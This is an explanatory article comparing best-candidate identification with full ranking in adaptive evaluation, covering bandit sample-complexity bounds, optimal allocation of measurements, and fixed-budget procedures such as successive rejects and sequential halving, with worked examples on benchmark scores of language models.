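# Finding the Best Candidate or Ranking Them All: Two Goals in Adaptive Evaluation

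## What is the difference between finding the best candidate and ranking them all?

Adaptive evaluation means comparing several candidates by noisy measurement and choosing each new measurement based on earlier results. The candidates might be language models on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), treatments in a clinical trial, or factory layouts in a computer simulation. The evaluator may want to know only which candidate is best, or may want to rank them all from best to worst. These two goals take different numbers of measurements, and the measurements should be divided differently among the candidates.

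### Candidates, measurements and gaps

*Candidates* are the things being compared. Much of the theory comes from work on multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines with unknown payouts, where a candidate is called an *arm*. A *measurement*, or *pull*, is one noisy observation of one candidate, such as a model's score on a single test question. A candidate's *mean score* is the average it would reach over unlimited measurements, or over the whole benchmark if the benchmark is finite. The *gap* between two candidates is the difference between their mean scores.

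Suppose model A would answer 70% of a very large benchmark correctly and model B 68%. If an evaluator asks each model 50 random questions, drawn separately for each, B will score higher more than a third of the time. Asking more questions makes this mistake rarer, but each one takes computing time, money and perhaps an expert grader's attention. The evaluator therefore has to decide how to divide a limited number of measurements among the candidates. This division is called the *allocation*. The simplest allocation, *uniform evaluation*, gives every candidate the same number of measurements.

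*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) describes a procedure for this kind of problem by three rules. A sampling rule picks the next candidate to measure based on the results so far, a stopping rule determines when measuring ends, and a recommendation rule turns the data into an answer. *Best-arm identification* means naming the candidate with the highest mean score without making any claim about the others, while *full ranking* means recovering the order of all the candidates by mean score.

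### Measuring for an answer and measuring for a reward

The original bandit problem has a different goal, which is to maximize the total reward earned from all measurements. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two examples. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are ill, so each patient who receives an inferior treatment suffers for it. The experimenter should therefore keep the *cumulative regret* low, which is the total shortfall, over all measurements, from what the best treatment would have achieved. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a skin cream finishes its tests before sales begin, and testing a poor formula costs no more than testing a good one, so only the formula it finally sells matters.

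The cream example is a case of *pure exploration*, where only the final answer counts. Most model evaluation is too, because a weak model's wrong answer to a test question harms nobody. Bubeck and his co-authors judge the outcome by *simple regret*, the gap between the truly best candidate and the one chosen.

In the long run, the methods that earn the highest rewards along the way do not give the best final answer. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be on some arrangement of the candidates. Good reward-earning methods measure each candidate that looks inferior a number of times that grows only with the logarithm of the total. If the best candidate does badly early on by chance, it may get too few further measurements to correct the error. This happens often enough that the method's simple regret shrinks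 no faster than a power of the number of measurements, whereas under uniform evaluation it shrinks exponentially. The result applies to large numbers of measurements. The same work contains theory and simulations in which reward-earning methods give the better final choice when the number is small or moderate.

### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

In pure exploration, an evaluator still has to trade reliability against the number of measurements, and there are two standard ways to do this. With *fixed confidence*, the evaluator caps the error probability at a chosen level δ, say 5%, and tries to minimise the number of measurements. With *fixed budget*, the evaluator starts with a given number of measurements and tries to minimise the error probability. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, 2010) gives a fixed-budget example in which a phone has a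 very short time to try radio channels before a call starts, and must then commit to one. A drug regulator who insists on a 5% error rate, however many patients that takes, is closer to fixed confidence.

Fixed-confidence and fixed-budget procedures behave differently when candidates are close. Jamieson and Nowak point out in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting* that a fixed-confidence procedure must stay within its error cap whatever the mean scores are, so it must keep measuring for as long as the two leading candidates are hard to separate. A fixed-budget procedure stops on schedule, so its answer is less reliable. One cannot always convert a result for one setting into a result for the other. For two candidates with bell-shaped noise of known size, Kaufmann and colleagues found that the two settings require equally many measurements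 in the limit of very small error probabilities. When each measurement is either right or wrong, fixed confidence requires more.

"Error" here usually means any wrong answer, so choosing a candidate 0.1 points below the best counts the same as choosing one 30 points below. Simple regret distinguishes the two. For naming a single best candidate, the choice between these measures often matters little. Audibert and colleagues note that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected simple regret is at most the error probability, and at least the error probability times the smallest gap to the best candidate.

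Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue for fixing neither quantity. They propose that an evaluator who can put a price on a measurement and on a wrong choice should minimise the expected total cost, and derive a suitable error rate and budget from that calculation. They object that people usually set δ at the same level whether an observation costs a hundredth of a cent or $100,000. The objection is fair, but their approach requires knowing the price of a mistake, and someone who publishes a leaderboard for strangers to use for their own purposes will rarely know it. Most of the theory of both goals uses fixed confidence or fixed budget.

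### Each goal as a set of pairwise facts

Why the two goals differ in difficulty is easier to see when each is written as a list of statements of the form "this candidate is better than that one". *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory of pure exploration on this idea, including a lower bound on the cost of reaching any such goal.

To show that one of K candidates is the best, assuming no exact ties, it is enough to show that it beats each of the other K−1. To establish a full ranking, it is enough to show that each candidate beats the one ranked just below it. That is also K−1 facts, because all the other comparisons follow from these.

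So the lists are equally long, but they contain different pairs. Suppose four models have mean scores of 80, 70, 61 and 60. To name the best, the evaluator must establish that the leader beats each of the other three, with gaps of 10, 19 and 20 points. Ranking all four requires the order of each neighbouring pair, with gaps of 10, 9 and 1. The top pair is on both lists. For every candidate below second place, the gap to the leader is the sum of the neighbouring gaps in between, so it is always larger than the gap to the candidate just above. Ranking all the candidates therefore means resolving the closest pairs in the field, most of which a search for the best can leave unresolved.

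Ranking has far more possible answers than finding the best candidate. Any of the K candidates could be the best, but they could be ranked in K! orders (K factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to K). With 8 candidates, there are 8 possible answers for the best and 40,320 possible rankings. Wu and colleagues single out ranking as particularly challenging for this reason. K−1 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking would be enough to confirm it, but the evaluator does not know in advance which candidates are neighbours.

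Ranking all the candidates takes more comparisons than finding the best one, even without noise. Suppose an evaluator compares two candidates at a time and always learns correctly which is better. Finding the best of 8 takes 7 comparisons, as in a knockout tournament, because every candidate except the winner has to lose at least once and each comparison produces only one loser. Sorting all 8 takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. Each comparison has two possible results, so 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, and 8 candidates have 40,320 possible orders. When the knockout tournament is over, 315 of those orders still fit the results, and finding the right one takes at least 9 more comparisons in the worst case. The difference grows with the number of candidates. For 100 candidates, finding the best takes 99 comparisons, while sorting them all takes at least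 525 in the worst case.

This example depends on the kind of measurement, however. If the evaluator could read off each candidate's exact mean score, the same 8 readings would both find the best candidate and rank all 8. Benchmarks do produce scores, but the scores are noisy, which is why ranking all the candidates takes more measurements than finding the best.

### What noise adds

With noise, a single measurement of each candidate no longer settles who is better, and the evaluator has to establish each fact by repetition. How much repetition depends on the gap. If single measurements of a candidate scatter around its mean score with standard deviation σ, the average of n of them scatters with standard deviation σ/√n. The difference between two such averages scatters a little more, by σ√(2/n). To get the order right with high probability, the evaluator needs the true gap Δ to be some multiple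 h of that scatter. Setting Δ = hσ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

n = 2h²σ²/Δ²

measurements of each candidate. Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, derive this formula for the general case of K candidates with bell-shaped noise of known and equal size, where h depends on K and on the error probability that the evaluator will accept. For two candidates and a 5% error probability, h is 1.645.

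The number of measurements is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. For right-or-wrong test questions, σ is at most 0.5. With that value, the formula gives 136 questions per model to separate two models 10 points apart, 542 for 5 points, and 13,528 for 1 point, which is more questions than many benchmarks contain.

In the example of the four models, the bottom two are 1 point apart. An evaluator who only wants the winner can ignore that gap, because both models trail the leader by about 20 points, and a few dozen questions are usually enough to show that. An evaluator who wants the full ranking has to find out which of the two is better, and this takes about a hundred times as many questions as the comparison at the top. A *near tie* is a pair like this, so close that separating the two candidates takes most of the budget.

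How much extra evaluation a full ranking needs depends on where the near tie falls. If the runner-up scored 79 instead of 70, both evaluators would have to separate it from the leader at 80, so skipping the full ranking would save a much smaller share of the total evaluation. With only two candidates, the goals are identical.

When two candidates tie exactly, the formula has no finite answer. If the benchmark is finite and the models give the same answer every time, the evaluator needs to ask each question at most once, because both mean scores are then known exactly. Otherwise, evaluators usually choose in advance the smallest gap worth detecting and accept either order for pairs closer than that. Statisticians call the range of gaps below this threshold the indifference zone.

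### Where the two problems come from

The indifference zone dates from the start of the field. In the 1940s, an agricultural or medical researcher comparing several grain varieties or drugs would typically test whether they all had the same mean. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, trace the field to a question Edward Paulson raised in 1949: if the means are not all the same, which is the best? In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer published a procedure that computes, before the experiment starts, how many observations to take from each population for a desired probability of a correct ranking. His framework covered several kinds of ranking, and Fabian (1962), in *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means*, treated choosing the largest mean as a special case of it. Bechhofer's procedure bases its sample size on the smallest gap worth detecting,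 so it takes far more observations than necessary when the real gaps are wide. Paulson's 1964 procedure takes one observation at a time from each candidate and drops candidates as soon as they are clearly inferior. Many current algorithms still use this method, called *elimination*.

From the 1990s, readily available computer simulation made such step-by-step procedures practical, and the field, by then known as ranking and selection, became a tool for choosing among simulated designs. Machine learning researchers came to the same problem from bandit theory and now usually call it best-arm identification, the name Audibert and colleagues used in 2010. Hong and colleagues explain that the two literatures share a goal and differ mainly in their assumptions about noise. Work on ranking and selection typically assumes bell-shaped noise of unknown size, while work on best-arm identification assumes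 bounded scores or noise with similarly thin tails. Both literatures are mostly about finding the single best candidate, despite the word "ranking" in the older name. Hong and colleagues list ranking all alternatives as a related problem and leave it out of their review.

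## How many measurements does each goal need?

An evaluator needs a number of measurements proportional to 1/Δ² to separate two candidates whose gap is Δ. With more candidates, the total is roughly a sum of such terms, one per candidate, and the goal determines which gap goes into each term. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) derives both sums from one algorithm that can either find the best candidate or rank them all.

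### One algorithm for both goals

The algorithm uses head-to-head comparisons, each of which shows only which of two candidates did better. It picks every opponent at random, so each candidate can be treated as a bandit arm whose mean score is the candidate's chance of beating a random opponent. Katariya, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling for Coarse Ranking*, note that the algorithm is also easy to adapt to direct measurement, such as giving a language model one test question at a time.

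Before starting, the evaluator chooses an error probability δ and the sizes of the groups into which the algorithm will sort the candidates. To find the best of n candidates, the evaluator asks for two groups, one holding the top candidate and the other holding the remaining n−1. To rank them all, the evaluator asks for n groups of one. Every candidate starts out undecided, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

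1. Measure each undecided candidate once and update its average.
2. Compute a margin of error, which shrinks as the measurements accumulate.
3. Sort the undecided candidates by their averages. If a candidate's average is more than four margins away from the nearest candidates in the groups above and below, put it in its group for good and stop measuring it.
4. Stop when no undecided candidates remain.

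With two groups, a weak candidate drops out once its average is more than four margins below the current leader's, even if it is close to other weak candidates. With n groups, a candidate must be at least four margins away from both its neighbours in the current order to drop out.

After t rounds, the margin is

α = √( log(125 n log(1.12 t) / δ) / t ),

where log is the natural logarithm. With this margin, there is a probability of at least 1−δ that every average stays within one margin of the true mean score for the whole run. The difference between two averages can then be wrong by up to two margins. The algorithm allows two more because the candidate that currently seems to hold, say, third place may not be the one that truly holds it. Heckel and colleagues show that the mean scores of those two candidates can differ by at most two margins, so a lead of four margins is always genuine.

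By the same reasoning, the algorithm can place a candidate at the latest when its gap to the neighbouring group exceeds eight margins, because its average must then be far enough away. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, apart from a slowly growing logarithm, so this takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/gap².

### The two sums

Adding up the rounds for all the candidates gives the cost of each goal. Write the mean scores in descending order as μ₁ > μ₂ > … > μₙ. For finding the best candidate, the sum is

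1/(μ₁ − μ₂)² + 1/(μ₁ − μ₂)² + 1/(μ₁ − μ₃)² + … + 1/(μ₁ − μₙ)².

Each candidate below the top contributes one over the square of its gap to the leader. The leader contributes the first term, which uses its gap to the runner-up. For a full ranking, the sum is

1/d₁² + 1/d₂² + … + 1/dₙ²,

where dᵢ is the gap between candidate i and its nearest neighbour in the ranking. A candidate's nearest neighbour is never further away than the leader, so the ranking sum is always at least as large.

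Heckel and colleagues proved that for any δ up to 0.14, the algorithm gives the right answer with probability at least 1−δ. The number of measurements it needs is at most a constant times log(n/δ) times the sum for the chosen goal, with each term in the sum multiplied by log(2 log(2/gap)).

They also proved a lower bound. Any algorithm that keeps its error probability below δ needs, on average, at least a constant times log(1/(2δ)) times the same sum. The proof uses a hypothetical change to one candidate's score. Suppose the evaluator wants the best candidate, and model C trails the leader by 20 points. If C scored 20 points higher, it would tie with the leader, and "C is not the best" would no longer be a safe answer. An algorithm that is reliable in both situations has to measure C often enough to tell them apart, and each measurement provides evidence at most proportional to the square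 of the 20-point gap. The same argument works for every candidate. For the leader, the change is a drop to the runner-up's level, so the leader's term contains the gap between them. The proof relies on an inequality by Kaufmann and colleagues that relates the number of measurements to how well they distinguish two situations.

The lower bound applies to algorithms that are reliable whenever all head-to-head win probabilities lie between 1/8 and 7/8, and it holds for sets of candidates whose win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8. If the better candidate nearly always wins, methods based on sorting can need far fewer comparisons.

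The logarithms that separate the two bounds are small. With five candidates and δ = 5%, log(n/δ) is 4.6 and log(1/(2δ)) is 2.3. The extra factor in each term is 1.5 for a gap of 0.2 and 2.4 for a gap of 0.01. The constants differ much more, from 1/16 in the proof of the lower bound to 654 in the proof of the upper bound. The theorem therefore describes how the number of measurements grows as gaps shrink, but it can't be used to decide how many test questions to use.

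In practice, the algorithm needs far fewer measurements than the upper bound if the evaluator narrows the margins. Heckel and colleagues simulated a search for the top two of five candidates with margins less than a quarter of the theoretical width, and the error rate still stayed within δ. With wide margins, the algorithm can be too conservative to be useful. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tested it on two datasets with 8 to 256 comparisons and found that it left many pairs unresolved and was almost exactly as accurate as counting wins. Unresolved pairs are to be expected from the margin formula, which, with ten candidates and δ = 10%, still requires two averages to differ by 84 percentage points after 256 rounds. Katariya and colleagues developed an alternative that measures only the candidates on either side of each unsettled group boundary, and it needed a half to a third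 as many measurements in their experiments.

### Three examples

Suppose five language models would score 0.80, 0.74, 0.60, 0.59 and 0.40 on a very large benchmark. The table shows each model's contribution to the two sums.

| Mean score | Gap that matters for finding the best | Term | Gap that matters for ranking | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.06 | 278 | 0.06 | 278 |
| 0.74 | 0.06 | 278 | 0.06 | 278 |
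| 0.60 | 0.20 | 25 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.59 | 0.21 | 23 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 6 | 0.19 | 28 |
| **Sum** | | **about 610** | | **about 20,600** |

The ranking sum is 34 times as large, almost entirely because of the near tie between third and fourth place.

These sums leave out the constants and logarithms, so they are not numbers of questions. Katariya and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of questions needed with direct measurement. It replaces the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well one right-or-wrong answer distinguishes two levels of accuracy. For these five models, the bound implies that any method that keeps its error rate below δ = 5% for all possible scores needs, on average, at least about 460 questions in total to find the best model and 20,900 to rank all five.

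Now suppose the scores are 0.80, 0.79, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The near tie is at the top, so the evaluator must resolve it for both goals. The first two models each add 10,000 to both sums. The other three together add only about 40 to the sum for the best and 300 to the sum for the ranking, for totals of about 20,040 and 20,300. Here the full ranking needs only about 1% more measurements than finding the best model.

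In the third example, n candidates are evenly spaced, with a gap of g between neighbours. In a ranking, each candidate's nearest neighbour is g away, so the sum is n/g². In a search for the best, the gaps to the leader are g, 2g, 3g and so on, and the sum is

(1/g²) × (1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …).

The series in brackets never exceeds 2.65, however many candidates there are. Adding another weak candidate at the bottom adds almost nothing to the sum for finding the best, but it adds 1/g² to the sum for ranking them all. With 20 candidates, the ranking sum is about 7.7 times as large as the sum for finding the best. Katariya and colleagues point out that for a full ranking of evenly spaced candidates, uniform evaluation does about as well as any adaptive method, because every candidate is equally hard to place.

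In practice, g usually shrinks as the field grows, because scores must fit between 0 and 1. If 100 candidates are spread evenly over that range, the sum is about 26,000 for finding the best and 980,000 for the full ranking. Real scores also bunch together, which makes ranking even harder. Katariya and colleagues collected 6,000 judgements of which of two Chicago street views looked safer, and estimated a score for each of the 100 images. The sum for a full ranking was 322 million. This estimate is unreliable because it depends mostly on the smallest gaps, which 6,000 judgements cannot measure precisely, but it does show that a full ranking of these images was far from feasible.

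The number of measurements an evaluator saves by looking only for the best candidate therefore depends on which candidates are nearly tied. This number is hard to predict before some testing, because the evaluator does not yet know the gaps between candidates.

The theorem also covers top-k identification, which means naming the k best candidates without ordering them. The relevant gap for a candidate in the top k is its distance to the candidate in place k+1, and for any other candidate it is the distance to the candidate in place k. Naming the top k can take fewer measurements than finding the single best. In the first example, the sum for the top two is about 180, compared with 610 for the winner, because the gap between second and third place is wide. For the top three it is about 20,100, because third and fourth place are nearly tied.

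### Exact ties

If two neighbouring candidates have the same mean score, the ranking sum is infinite. The algorithm then measures the pair forever unless noise makes the two look different, which happens with probability at most δ. Ties below the leader don't make the sum for finding the best infinite. Heckel and colleagues require scores to differ only across group boundaries, and with two groups the only boundary is just below the leader. If the fourth model in the first example scored 0.60 instead of 0.59, the sum for the best would rise by about 2. *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (2026) makes the same assumption, requiring a unique best candidate "although the other means may tie".

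A tie for first place does affect the search for the best candidate. Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, observes that most of the theory assumes a single best candidate, and that standard algorithms may waste measurements trying to separate equally good leaders. Being willing to accept either leader isn't enough to fix this, because no finite amount of data can distinguish an exact tie from a small enough lead, and with even a tiny lead only one answer is right. Truong assumes that the evaluator knows in advance how many candidates share the top score. If the evaluator knows there are two, and two candidates are clearly ahead of the rest, either is a correct answer. The number of measurements needed is then finite and depends on the gap between the joint leaders and the other candidates.

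Evaluators rarely have this knowledge, so a more practical solution is to tolerate small errors. Katariya and colleagues let the evaluator choose a tolerance ε and accept a candidate in the wrong group if its score is within ε of belonging there. Each candidate then adds at most 2/ε² to the sum in their upper bound, even if it is tied with another.

*Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) instead allows a fixed number of candidates to be in the wrong group, whatever their scores. In the first example, the sum for naming the top three exactly was about 20,100. If one of the three names may be wrong, the sum falls to about 41, because the algorithm no longer has to decide between the models at 0.60 and 0.59. When scores are evenly spread, allowing h mistakes reduces the number of comparisons by a factor roughly proportional to h.

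### Sharper bounds

Later work has settled which of the extra logarithms are necessary for finding the best candidate. One source is that the evaluator does not know the gaps. An evaluator who knew the gap between two candidates could fix the number of measurements in advance. Otherwise, the evaluator has to keep checking whether the data are conclusive, and each check is another opportunity to be misled by chance. In 1964 the statistician R. H. Farrell showed that for two candidates, not knowing the gap Δ can raise the number of measurements needed from order 1/Δ² to order log log(1/Δ)/Δ² as Δ approaches zero.

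For a long time, the best algorithms needed this extra factor of measurements for every candidate. Chen and Li (2015), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification*, found an algorithm that needs the full factor only for the runner-up. For every other candidate, the extra factor is at most of order log log n. They also proved that some sets of candidates require a factor of that size, and conjectured a formula for the number of measurements each individual set needs. Chen and Li (2016), in *Open Problem*, put the conjecture to other researchers, and *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification* (2016) made partial progress on it. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, and Yao, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification*, both proved it in September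 2026. Yao, Zhao and Zhou also checked their main theorems with the proof-checking language Lean.

The formula applies to bell-shaped noise of known size, a unique best candidate and δ below 0.1. Up to constant factors, the smallest possible average number of measurements is

H × (log(1/δ) + Ent),

where H is the sum for finding the best without the leader's own term. The new quantity, Ent, is the *gap entropy*. To calculate it, divide the candidates into classes so that the gaps to the leader within a class differ by less than a factor of two, and work out each class's share p of the total H. Ent is then the sum of p log(1/p) over the classes. It is zero if all the gaps are of similar size, and it reaches log d if d classes contribute equally.

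Aronow and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why entropy appears. An algorithm is allowed a total error probability of δ, which it must divide among the classes. The division that needs the fewest measurements gives each class a share of δ proportional to its share of H, and the number of measurements is then exactly the formula above. A single algorithm that knows none of the gaps in advance can achieve this number for every set of candidates, apart from an added term for Farrell's two-candidate penalty.

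On an ordinary benchmark, the entropy makes little difference. For the five models in the first example, it is about 0.5, while log(1/δ) is 3.0 at δ = 5%. To match log(1/δ), the entropy would need at least 20 classes, with the largest gap more than 200,000 times the smallest. The sum of 1/gap² alone is therefore a good guide to how the number of measurements needed to find the best candidate varies between sets of candidates.

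The number of candidates, n, can also add a logarithmic factor to the measurements a full ranking needs. For ranking from head-to-head comparisons, Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019) proved in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* that if the gaps are not too unequal, or δ is small enough relative to 1/n, every algorithm needs the ranking sum multiplied by a factor of log(n/δ). This is because a mistake on any pair of neighbours makes the final ranking wrong, so the algorithm has to divide its allowed error probability among all the pairs. In a search for the best, a weak candidate that does well by luck adds some measurements, but the answer is still right as long as the true leader isn't eliminated. With 100 candidates and δ = 5%, log(n/δ) is 7.6 and log(1/δ) is 3.0, so in a large field where no near tie dominates, the two sums understate how many more measurements a full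 ranking needs.

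## Why do the two goals call for different sampling?

The sums of 1/gap² give roughly the number of measurements each goal needs. A sharper lower bound also gives the best way to divide those measurements among the candidates. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved this bound for finding the best candidate. Wu and colleagues extended it to every goal that can be stated as a list of pairwise facts, including a full ranking.

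### What the measurements have to rule out

The gap sums come from a proof that changes one candidate's score at a time. The sharper bound also allows changes to several scores at once. Suppose three candidates have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0, each measurement has bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ = 1, and the evaluator wants to name the best candidate. A reliable procedure must collect enough data to tell these means apart from every *alternative*, which is any set of means with a different winner, such as 1.4, 1.6 and 0.

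With this kind of noise, one measurement of candidate a provides on average (μₐ − λₐ)²/2σ² units of evidence against an alternative in which its mean is λₐ instead of μₐ. If candidate a receives a share wₐ of the measurements, the average evidence per measurement is the sum of wₐ(μₐ − λₐ)²/2σ² over all the candidates. Kaufmann and colleagues' inequality requires the total evidence against each alternative to reach (1−2δ) log((1−δ)/δ), which is 2.65 for δ = 5%. The minimum number of measurements an allocation needs therefore depends on the alternative against which it yields the least evidence per measurement.

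The hardest alternatives are near misses, in which a rival just catches up with the leader. The least conspicuous way to produce one is to move the means of the leader and rival a to a common value and leave all the others alone. The common value that yields the least evidence is the average of the two means weighted by their shares, (w₁μ₁ + wₐμₐ)/(w₁ + wₐ). Substituting it gives the evidence per measurement against this alternative:

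[w₁wₐ/(w₁ + wₐ)] × (μ₁ − μₐ)²/2σ².

To find the best candidate, the evaluator should choose the shares that maximize the smallest of these values across all rivals a.

For a full ranking, an alternative is any set of means that reverses at least one pair of neighbours, so the evaluator should maximise the smallest value over neighbouring pairs instead:

[wᵢwᵢ₊₁/(wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁)] × (μᵢ − μᵢ₊₁)²/2σ².

For either goal, 2.65 divided by the maximised value is the smallest average number of measurements that any procedure can achieve at δ = 5%.

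Each of these expressions, multiplied by the total number of measurements, equals half the square of the gap in standard errors. The optimal allocation therefore makes the smallest such gap among the pairs on the goal's list as large as possible. At δ = 5%, every pair on the list must be at least 2.3 standard errors apart.

### The shares for means of 2, 1 and 0

Take the best candidate first. Garivier and Kaufmann show that at the optimum the evidence is the same for every rival, and that with equal noise the squares of the rivals' shares add up to the square of the leader's share. Write x₂ and x₃ for the shares of the second and third candidates divided by the leader's share. The gaps to the leader are 1 and 2, so the two conditions are

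x₂² + x₃² = 1 and 1² × x₂/(1 + x₂) = 2² × x₃/(1 + x₃).

The second condition simplifies to x₃ = x₂/(4 + 3x₂). Substituting this into the first condition gives x₂ = 0.990 and x₃ = 0.142. The three shares are in the ratio 1 : 0.990 : 0.142, or 46.9%, 46.4% and 6.7%. The evidence per measurement is 0.469 × (0.990/1.990) × ½ = 0.1167, so finding the best candidate takes at least 2.65/0.1167 = 22.7 measurements on average.

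In the ranking, both neighbouring gaps are 1. By symmetry the top and bottom candidates get the same share w, which leaves 1 − 2w for the middle one. The evidence per measurement is then

½ × w(1 − 2w)/(1 − w),

which is largest at w = 1 − 1/√2 = 0.293. The shares are 29.3%, 41.4% and 29.3%, the evidence per measurement is 0.0858, and the ranking takes at least 30.9 measurements, or 36% more.

The middle candidate gets the most measurements in the ranking because it belongs to both pairs. The bottom candidate's share rises from 7% to 29% because it is now compared with the middle candidate, 1 point away, instead of the leader, 2 points away.

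The same formulas show what happens when an evaluator uses an allocation designed for the other goal. The table gives the minimum average number of measurements at δ = 5%.

| Allocation | Shares (%) | To find the best | To rank all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for finding the best | 47, 46, 7 | 23 | 91 |
| Optimal for ranking | 29, 41, 29 | 31 | 31 |
| Uniform | 33, 33, 33 | 32 | 32 |

Uniform evaluation is within 3% of the optimum for ranking these candidates, but it takes 40% more measurements than necessary to find the best one. Allocating measurements in the way that is optimal for finding the best candidate makes a full ranking take about three times the optimal number, because the bottom candidate gets so few of them.

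### When the near tie is at the bottom

The optimal allocations for the two goals look fairly similar when candidates are evenly spaced, but they can be almost opposite. This happens with the four models from the start, which score 80, 70, 61 and 60, if we treat the noise as bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 0.5 (50 points). Finding the best model takes at least about 610 questions, with optimal shares of about 44%, 43%, 7% and 6%, so most questions go to the top two models. Ranking all four takes at least about 53,500 questions, with optimal shares of about 0.5%, 0.5%, 49.5% and 49.5%, so nearly all go to the bottom two.

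In a search for the best, the leader usually gets the largest share of measurements, because every comparison that matters includes it. If all K−1 rivals are tied and the noise is equal, the leader should get √(K−1) times as many measurements as each rival. With ten candidates, that means 25% for the leader and 8.3% for each of the others. With right-or-wrong questions, the noise depends on a candidate's accuracy, so the runner-up can get more than the leader. In an example from Garivier and Kaufmann, candidates with accuracies of 50%, 10% and 2% have optimal shares of about 39%, 42% and 19%.

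For bell-shaped noise, the exact lower bound on the number of measurements lies between 2σ² × (the gap sum for finding the best) × 2.65 and twice that amount. For means of 2, 1 and 0 with σ² = 1, the gap sum is 2.25, so the range is 11.9 to 23.9. The exact bound is 22.7, near the top of that range.

Wu and colleagues also allow measurements of different candidates to cost different amounts, as doses of different vaccines do in a clinical trial. Their bound then applies to the total cost, and the evaluator should maximise the evidence per unit of cost. With two candidates and equal noise, the number of measurements of each candidate should be inversely proportional to the square root of its price per measurement. A candidate that costs four times as much per measurement as the other should get half as many measurements.

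### Procedures for a fixed budget

The optimal shares depend on the means, which the evaluator doesn't know at the start, so practical procedures adjust the allocation as results come in. Three common procedures work with a fixed budget.

*Successive rejects*, which Audibert and colleagues introduced in 2010, drops one candidate at a time. With K candidates and a budget of n measurements, it works as follows:

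1. Compute L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.
2. In phase k, measure every remaining candidate until it has (n − K)/(L × (K + 1 − k)) measurements in total, rounded up.
3. Drop the candidate with the lowest average.
4. Repeat until one candidate is left, after K−1 phases.

*Sequential halving*, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced in 2013, drops half of the candidates at a time:

1. Divide the budget equally among log₂K rounds, rounding up if K is not a power of two.
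2. In each round, divide that round's measurements equally among the remaining candidates.
3. Drop the half with the lowest averages.
4. Name the last candidate left.

Suppose an evaluator has 8 models and 2,400 measurements. Sequential halving splits these into three rounds of 800. In the first, each model gets 100 measurements, and four drop out. In the second, each of the remaining four gets 200 more, and two drop out. In the last, the two finalists get 400 more each. The finalists end up with 700 measurements each, the two models dropped in the second round with 300 each, and the four dropped in the first with 100 each. The table compares this with successive rejects, which uses 2,396 of the 2,400 measurements because of rounding.

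| Order of survival | Successive rejects | Sequential halving | Uniform evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each finalist | 540 | 700 | 300 |
| 3rd | 360 | 300 | 300 |
| 4th | 270 | 300 | 300 |
| 5th | 216 | 100 | 300 |
| 6th | 180 | 100 | 300 |
| 7th | 155 | 100 | 300 |
| 8th | 135 | 100 | 300 |

The extra measurements make the comparison between the finalists more precise. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.4. If two such models each answer n separately drawn questions, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.4 × √(2/n). That is about 0.021 for the finalists and 0.057 for two early losers, compared with 0.033 for any pair under uniform evaluation. If the finalists' true accuracies are 82% and 78%, the worse one comes out ahead about 3% of the time with 700 questions each and about 11% of the time with 300. The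 order of the early losers is less reliable than under uniform evaluation because they answer fewer questions.

Sequential halving can eliminate the best model early, when each model has only 100 measurements. In the first round, though, this happens only if at least four of the other seven models score higher. The original version chooses which models advance using only the current round's measurements, which makes the proof easier. Ignoring earlier rounds leaves 400 measurements for each finalist instead of 700 and raises the standard error to 0.028.

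Neither procedure needs to know the gaps. As Goldberger (2026) summarises in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, the error probability of successive rejects is, up to a constant, at most exp(−n/(H₂ log K)), where H₂ is the largest value of j/(gap to the leader)² over the candidates in places j = 2 to K. Carpentier and Locatelli proved in 2016 that no procedure can improve on the order of this rate in the worst case.

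The third procedure, *optimal computing budget allocation* (OCBA), comes from simulation, where Chun-Hung Chen introduced it in the mid-1990s. It estimates the optimal shares directly:

1. Measure every candidate a few times, and estimate its mean and the standard deviation of its noise.
2. Set each rival's target in proportion to (standard deviation/gap to the leader)².
3. Divide each rival's target by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up. The leader's target is the square root of this sum times the leader's own standard deviation.
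4. Spend the next measurements on the candidates furthest below their targets, update the estimates and repeat until the budget runs out.

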